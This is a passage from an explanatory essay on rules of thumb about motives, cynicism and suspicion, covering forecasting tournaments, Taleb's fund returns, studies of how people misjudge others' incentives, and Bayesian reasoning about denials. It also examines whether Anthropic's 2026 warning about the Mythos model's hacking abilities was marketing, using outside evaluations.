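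The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament of this kind in 2022, with superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median specialist put it at 6%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Scoring can't settle the disagreement either. No one could score the forecasts after an extinction, and if humanity survives, forecasts of 1% and 6% earn Brier scores of 0.0001 and 0.0036, a tiny difference on a single question.

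By 2025, many of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The two groups had been about equally accurate, and both had underestimated how fast AI would improve. So the short-term record gave no strong reason to prefer either group's view of extinction risk, and Tetlock's claim that forecasting skill might extend to such risks remains unproven. The tournament did show how far apart the two groups were, which would be hard to learn if they had only called the risk "serious".

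### Taleb's own record

Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to be as open about his investments as they were about their forecasts, which outsiders can download and score. Taleb advises Universa, a fund that insures investors against crashes. Universa announced a return of 4,144% for the crash of March 2020, but Aaron Brown, a financial columnist, argued that the fund had calculated this as a percentage of the monthly premium. Tetlock shared a summary of Brown's argument in which the true return was 12.8%, compared with an average loss of 0.22% in other months.

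Both percentages could describe the same payout. A gain of 4,144% on a $1 insurance premium is $41.44, which is 12.8% of a $324 portfolio. The smaller figure measures how much the insurance helped someone who owned the whole portfolio.

Taleb and his co-authors replied that Universa's audited returns had always been available to qualified investors, and that Brown had a conflict of interest and never asked to see them. They also thought the challenge unscientific, because one fund's results can't prove or disprove a mathematical argument. They are right about that. But on the same page they ask why superforecasters aren't rich if they are so good, so they too treat money as evidence of skill.

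Taleb's rule for forecasters is "tell them what you have in your portfolio". He meets it in one sense, since it is public knowledge that his fund bets on crashes. But only wealthy investors may see the fund's returns, so the public cannot check whether those bets have made money. On Brown's figures, the gain from one month like March 2020 would cover the losses from about 58 ordinary months, so the strategy makes money only if such months come more often than about once every five years.

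## Where do rules about motives and corruption break down?

Asking forecasters what is in their portfolios is a streetwise heuristic because it judges people by what they stand to gain or lose. Fat Tony judges the bank employees who sell him houses in the same way. To use such a rule well, he has to know roughly how much people care about the gain, and experiments suggest that most of us overestimate this.

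### How much do other people care about money?

In the mid-1990s a test-preparation company asked 486 people preparing for the American law school entrance exam why they wanted to be lawyers. Sixty-four percent said the law appealed to them intellectually or had always interested them. Only 12% thought this was true of their peers, and 62% thought their peers were pursuing law for the money.

*On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships* (Heath, 1999) cites this survey and reports further tests. In one, 74 business students in Chicago ranked eight reasons for working, then guessed how customer service staff at Citibank had ranked them.

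| Reason for working | Students' own ranking | Students' guess about the staff | Staff's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new things | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Developing skills | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Feeling good about oneself | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pay | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Doing something worthwhile | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Praise from a manager | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Benefits | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Job security | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The students guessed that the staff would rank all four outward rewards (pay, security, benefits and praise) at the top, but only one of them belonged there. They also made guesses about Citibank's managers and their own classmates, and Heath promised $10 to anyone whose guesses were accurate enough overall. About half expected to win, and 12% did. If they had assumed everyone shared their own priorities, 62% would have won.

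Students with more experience as managers did no better. Working with people every day didn't remove the error either. Managers at Citibank overestimated how much their own staff cared about outward rewards, and the staff overestimated how much their typical co-worker did. The students' error was larger for people whose jobs they would have disliked. Tony would hate to be an actuary, so he might conclude that Dr. John does it for the money.

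Heath measured what people said about their motives, and someone who works for the money may not like to admit it. He replies that the task was to predict those answers, so a shrewd judge would have allowed for vanity. That is a good defence of the scoring, but Tony needs to know what a bank employee will do, and a person who ranks pay seventh may still leave for a better-paid job.

In 1998, Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner asked students whether they would give blood, either unpaid or for $15. The payment raised the share who said yes by about ten percentage points, but students expected it to raise the share among their peers by about thirty. Students also overestimated how much smokers and non-smokers would disagree about smoking restrictions.

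People may even exaggerate their own selfishness. Miller (2001), in *The norm of self-interest*, argues that Western cultures treat self-interest as normal and proper, so people act and speak as though they cared about it more than they do. A man who gives to a charity because he likes it may tell his friends he did it for the tax deduction. If Miller is right, Tony could spend years listening to people explain themselves and conclude that they are more selfish than they are.

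We also expect other people to be biased in their own favour. Kruger and Gilovich (1999), in *"Naive Cynicism" in Everyday Theories of Responsibility Assessment*, asked married couples, video game players, debaters and darts players to divide responsibility for good and bad results they had produced together. Participants also estimated how others would divide it, and expected them to favour themselves. According to *Naive Cynicism In Psychology*, a summary of the study, however, husbands and wives took a share of the blame as well as the credit.

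Distrust of the other side's motives can lead people to turn down offers that would benefit them, according to a review of negotiation research summarised by the British Psychological Society. People were more suspicious of an offer if they knew it came from a sales expert, and they judged a whole group by its least trustworthy member. Novices were more likely than others to think negotiation is always a contest, so this kind of suspicion isn't necessarily a product of experience.

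Incentives still matter. Gagne and Hewett (2024) note that people have named pay systems as a major cause of the 2008 financial crisis, the collapse of Enron and misconduct in Australian finance. They wonder whether those scandals would have happened if the people designing the pay had held different beliefs about what motivates employees. A firm that believes its staff care only about bonuses will probably offer little else, and may attract people who fit that belief.

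"Assume that others want what you want" was a good simple rule for predicting Citibank's staff, most of whom were presumably honest, but it would be a poor way to spot Madoff. Tony could accept all of Heath's results and still worry about the one seller in twenty who is different. That is reasonable as long as he doesn't treat the other 19 with the same suspicion.

### Are cynics better judges?

A cynic does treat them the same way, because he believes that self-interest drives nearly everything people do. People tend to think cynics are intelligent. Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019), in *The cynical genius illusion*, described two people to 195 Americans. One thought that most people would lie or cheat if they gained by it, and the other, an idealist, thought they would not. Participants then chose between the two for various tasks. On average, they chose the cynic for 70% of the mental tasks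 and abilities, such as solving a maths problem, but for only 6% of the social tasks, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager.

Some of that preference came from the wording. When the researchers described the second person's views as "positive" instead of "idealistic", the cynic's share of the mental tasks fell to 56%. German students, who saw two people's unlabelled questionnaire answers, gave the cynic 62%.

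But among about 9,200 German adults, people with higher scores on reading, maths, science and reasoning tests tended to be less cynical, with a correlation of −0.25. A second study used ability tests that 879 Germans had taken at age 16 to 18. Those with higher scores were less cynical one to seven years later, although the correlation was only −0.17.

Stavrova and Ehlebracht then compared about 190,000 people in 30 countries. The table shows some of the correlations between cynicism and skill with numbers. The middle column combines two international ratings, one of how well a country controls corruption and one of how far people can rely on its laws and courts.

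| Country | Rule of law and control of corruption | Correlation between cynicism and numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | −0.81 | −0.04 |
| Greece | 0.18 | −0.09 |
| Poland | 0.67 | −0.14 |
| United States | 1.47 | −0.21 |
| Germany | 1.72 | −0.25 |
| Singapore | 1.93 | +0.03 |
| Denmark | 2.10 | −0.28 |

Across all 30 countries, highly skilled people were more cynical where corruption was worse, while people with the lowest skill scores were about equally cynical everywhere. Skilled people were much less cynical than others in Denmark, but hardly less so in Russia. Singapore is an exception, since it has little corruption but almost no correlation between skill and cynicism.

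The researchers suggest that the most able people adjust their suspicion to the country they live in, while constant suspicion is a safe default for people who can't tell how risky a place is. They also mention research in which intelligent people were not much better than others at telling which strangers to trust. So the advantage seems to come from judging how common cheating is (the base rate) rather than from reading faces.

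These correlations are weak. The average for numeracy, −0.16, means that cynicism and numeracy share less than 3% of their variation. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because education may help people avoid fraud and live among honest neighbours, giving them less reason to be cynical. And a person could be bad at arithmetic but good at spotting crooks, a skill the tests did not measure. In the job-interview experiment described earlier, though, trusting people were better at detecting lies.

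Suspicion should match the setting, no matter who is cleverer. Suppose a deal with an honest stranger earns Tony $100 and a deal with a crook loses him $400. He should deal with strangers only if fewer than 20% of them are crooks. On average, he would gain $75 per deal in a town where 5% are crooks, but lose $100 per deal in a town where 40% are. If he learned to refuse everyone in the second town and kept doing so in the first, he would miss out on an average of $75 per deal and still think he was being shrewd.

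Something like this may happen to real cynics. Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2015), in *Cynical Beliefs About Human Nature and Income*, argue that cynics earn less because they avoid cooperation and spend too much on protecting themselves from exploitation. Yet plenty of people are cynical despite such costs, which *Toward a social psychology of cynicism* (2023) calls the "cynicism paradox". This is partly because people who refuse to trust a stranger seldom find out that they were wrong, as Tony seldom does with the honest sellers he turns away. Stavrova and Ehlebracht also blame fiction, where clever cynics such as Sherlock Holmes turn out to be right because their worlds have far more villains than ours.

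### The guard who always says "no burglar"

A rule can also be right almost every time and still be useless. Scott Alexander's *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* describes a security guard at a pillow shop that few people would want to rob. Whenever he hears a noise, it is the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but Alexander points out that the owner could replace him with a rock that has "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it.

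Suppose the guard hears 1,000 noises and one of them is a burglar. If he always says "no burglar", he makes one mistake. A more careful guard investigates the strangest noises and catches the burglar, but raises ten false alarms, so he is right only 99% of the time. If a burglary costs $20,000 and a false alarm costs $50, the careful guard's mistakes cost $500 and the first guard's single mistake costs $20,000.

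The lazy guard always says "no burglar", whether or not there is one. By Bayes' rule, his answer leaves the odds unchanged, so an owner who thought the chance of a burglar was 0.1% should still think so after asking him.

The owner can easily miss this. Alexander imagines someone who is 99.9% sure that nothing is wrong, consults several experts who all agree, and becomes 99.999% sure. If the experts were secretly using the same rule of thumb as everyone else, that person should have stayed at 99.9%.

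Employers may even select for such experts. In another of Alexander's stories, a volcano has a one in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, and a queen promotes whichever advisers have been right. An adviser who always says "no eruption" has a 97% chance of getting through a 30-year career without an error. One who studies the lava and raises a false alarm in 5% of years has a 79% chance of raising at least one over the same period. When the volcano erupts after five hundred years, the court has only advisers who always say "no eruption".

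A habitual cynic has the opposite problem from the guard, because he always raises the alarm. Anyone who called every cryptocurrency company a scam was right about FTX, but he couldn't have helped a customer choose between FTX and an exchange that still had its customers' money.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Rock is Strong*, objects that these people are more useful than Alexander allows. The guard's main job is to be seen, because his presence deters burglars and pleases insurers. Unlike a rock, he would also get up if somebody shouted "Stop, thief!" And a nervous new guard who thinks every noise has an even chance of being a burglar would do much better if he were reminded that it is nearly always the wind.

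Mowshowitz also defends Alexander's doctor, who tells every patient that it's nothing and misses two or three serious illnesses in her career. At two patients an hour for 40 years, she would see 160,000. If she missed three cancers, two of them treatable, she could have saved one in every 80,000 patients. Testing everybody would have cost a lot and led to unnecessary treatment. Similarly, the lazy guard would be the better choice if each false alarm cost more than $2,000. But somebody has to calculate that threshold, using numbers that a guard who has stopped listening can't supply.

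A third objection concerns a futurist who dismisses every new invention. Alexander says this futurist gets the best Brier score, and Mowshowitz answers that the first real surprise would ruin it. Neither is quite right, because ignoring rare events worsens a Brier score only slightly. If one prediction in 1,000 comes true and the futurist gives them all 0%, a forecaster who gives them all 0.1% beats him by only a millionth. The surprise would ruin his score only under a logarithmic rule. So an organiser who uses the Brier score may hardly notice that a forecaster has stopped examining each case.

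Mowshowitz points out that a rule that is usually right can feel as safe to the person using it as one that is always right. A rule that rejects every perpetual motion machine will never fail, because they are physically impossible, while a rule that rejects every odd-sounding medical treatment might be right 90% of the time.

### Was the Mythos warning marketing?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it was much better than earlier models at finding weaknesses in software and working out how to exploit them. The company did not release the model to the public, but let selected organisations use it to secure their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing, which included up to $100 million in usage credits.

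Tony would ask who gains from such a warning and would quickly point to Anthropic. The company sells AI models, and a reputation for having one too powerful to release could attract customers and investors.

Several people were suspicious at the time. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and the company was "planting seeds in the hype garden". The sceptic openly appealed to gut feeling but also complained specifically that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. The journalist Tom Quinn called the model "much-hyped". In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin replied to critics who said Anthropic had confused the press and his organisation, 80,000 Hours, into exaggerating. He put himself at "50/50" on whether they were right.

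A motive to say something is a reason to give the statement less weight, but it doesn't make the statement false. Suppose you thought, before Anthropic's warning, that there was a 30% chance its next model would be a big advance in hacking. If Anthropic would be 90% likely to issue the warning after a big advance and 30% likely otherwise, the warning triples the odds and raises your estimate to 56%. If Anthropic would be 90% likely to issue it in either case, your estimate should stay at 30%. To go below 30%, you'd have to think the company was more likely to give the warning when it was false than when it was true.

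How soon others could check also matters. Anthropic let outside companies and a government body use the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a "step up" over earlier models, with significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

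In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats exploiting a known flaw and finding a new one as separate skills. For the first, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic had devised one of the four tests that contributed most to the jump, but the British institute had devised another.

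Some sceptics had said that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found some basis for this claim, because some early tests used an unfinished version of the model that was very close to GPT-5.5. On several other tests, both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But they had also started spending far more on looking for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, widely used software that other AI tools had already searched. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the new model found more than those tools had. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and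 is better at identifying which flaws are serious.

So the warning was right about exploiting flaws and may have overstated the advance in finding them. Asking who gains could not have shown which claim was sound, because Anthropic gained from both. The other witnesses had motives too. Palo Alto Networks, which praised the model's ability to find flaws, sells security products, and a maintainer may enjoy reporting that his code held up well. The sceptic's complaint about access was more useful than the one about hype, because outside testing could address it and soon began to.

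### When a denial counts as proof

Another of Alexander's characters is a weatherman who always says there won't be a hurricane. When one finally sinks the town's ships, he asks whether people have noticed that some of his critics have business connections with rival towns, and the town keeps him on. If the critics had no such connections, he could have accused them of envy. Every critic has some motive for speaking, so a person who rejects criticism because the critic has a motive never has to accept any.

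Suspicion of motives is especially hard to refute because motives can't be observed directly. The economist Robin Hanson writes in *The Cynic's Conundrum* that even when people consciously have high motives, a cynic can claim that low ones explain their behaviour better. The cynic is sometimes right. But if the cynic says that a nurse who takes a bribe is selfish, and that a nurse who refuses one is selfishly protecting her reputation, the theory doesn't help predict which nurse will take it.

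Probability theory limits what a denial can prove. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a post on LessWrong, discusses the principle that your present belief must equal the average of the beliefs you expect to hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(guilty) = P(guilty | denies) × P(denies) + P(guilty | doesn't deny) × P(doesn't deny)

If a denial would make you more suspicious, the lack of one has to make you less suspicious, because it would be inconsistent for both outcomes to raise your suspicion.

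Suppose Tony thinks there is a 20% chance that his partner is stealing, and asks him. A thief would deny it 95% of the time, and an honest man 99% of the time (the other 1% of honest men are too offended to answer). After a denial, the chance of theft falls to 19.3%. If the partner doesn't deny it, the chance rises to 56%. The denial is very weak evidence of innocence, so Tony is right not to be reassured by it. But if he thinks "he would say that" and raises his estimate to 30%, he has made a mistake.

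A denial can be evidence of guilt if guilty people are more likely than innocent people to make it. An employee who denies a theft that nobody has mentioned has probably revealed his guilt. If so, Tony should have become slightly less suspicious of all the employees who said nothing.

The Madoff case is a harder example. Markopolos believed that the financial industry had captured the SEC, but an inquiry by Kotz, the SEC's own inspector general, found no improper influence on its staff. A suspicious reader could fairly say that Kotz had a reason to protect the SEC, and give his finding less weight. But that reader can't count the finding as further evidence of capture unless he would have counted the opposite finding as evidence against it. Kotz's report was also very damaging to the SEC in other ways, which would be surprising if he were trying to protect it.

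### When crooks learn the rule

Swindlers, unlike the fires firefighters face, can change their behaviour once people learn to recognise them. Mowshowitz describes a similar problem with an interviewer who hires anyone with a degree from a top college and long experience. The rule may work well at first, but once people know about it, some will concentrate on getting the degree and learn little else, and people rejected by better employers will know where to apply. He thinks such a rule works less well the more widely and openly people use it.

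The earlier used-car rule, never to buy from anyone who refuses an independent inspection, shows how far this can go. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sellers have doctored the mileage. At first, 80% of the crooks refuse an inspection, as do 10% of the honest sellers, who can't be bothered. Then the crooks learn to agree and recommend a friendly mechanic, and only 10% of them refuse.

| | Before crooks adapt | After |
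|---|---|---|
| Crooks who refuse | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Honest sellers who refuse | 95 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of crooks among sellers who refuse | 30% | 5% |
| Share of crooks among sellers who agree | 1.2% | 5% |

The rule no longer distinguishes crooks from honest sellers, but the buyer still turns away 95 honest sellers. He may be worse off than with no rule, because he relaxes when a seller agrees. If crooks became more willing to agree than honest sellers, a refusal would be a mild sign of honesty.

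Madoff would not have looked like a swindler by several popular tests. He let outsiders collect fees that a greedy man would have kept. He also worked for decades in a respectable business that regulators had examined, and he used those examinations in his sales pitch. We don't know how much of this he planned, but anyone who looked for greed or a shady past as warning signs would have felt safe.

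A sign of honesty stays useful for longer if it is hard to fake. A crooked car seller can easily agree to an inspection by a mechanic he has chosen, but preparing for one by a mechanic the buyer picks that morning is much harder. Madoff could invent his own trading records, but he could not so easily fake the Depository Trust Company's.

### Noticing that a rule has stopped working

No one will tell Tony when his rule is out of date, but he can test it by writing down his next 20 verdicts. If he calls 19 of the 20 people crooks, he may work in an area where most sellers are crooks, but he should check whether anything a seller does could change his answer. He could also write down beforehand what would count as a mistake. If he finds a new explanation for every miss but accepts every hit without question, he has probably stopped testing his rule.

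The people he refuses are harder to learn about. He could make a few small deals with them, for amounts he can afford to lose. If half of them were crooks who cheat at every chance, the probability of five honest deals in a row would be 3%. Five such deals would therefore be a good reason to doubt the rule, unless the crooks were behaving well in the hope of a larger deal later. Patient swindlers may do this, so the test suits a trade in which people meet once.

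The buyer can also watch for reassurance he hasn't asked for. When sellers start handing over inspection reports before he mentions them, they have learned what buyers look for. Some will be honest people saving time, but he can no longer infer as much from a report, and he should start choosing the mechanic himself.

Finally, the incentives behind the rule may change. If the bank starts paying the employees who sell Tony houses a share of each sale, they will turn down his low offers, and he will find out within days. A change that made people more honest would be harder to spot. If the bank replaced a crooked branch manager, Tony might go on avoiding that branch for years, because by staying away he would never see the difference.
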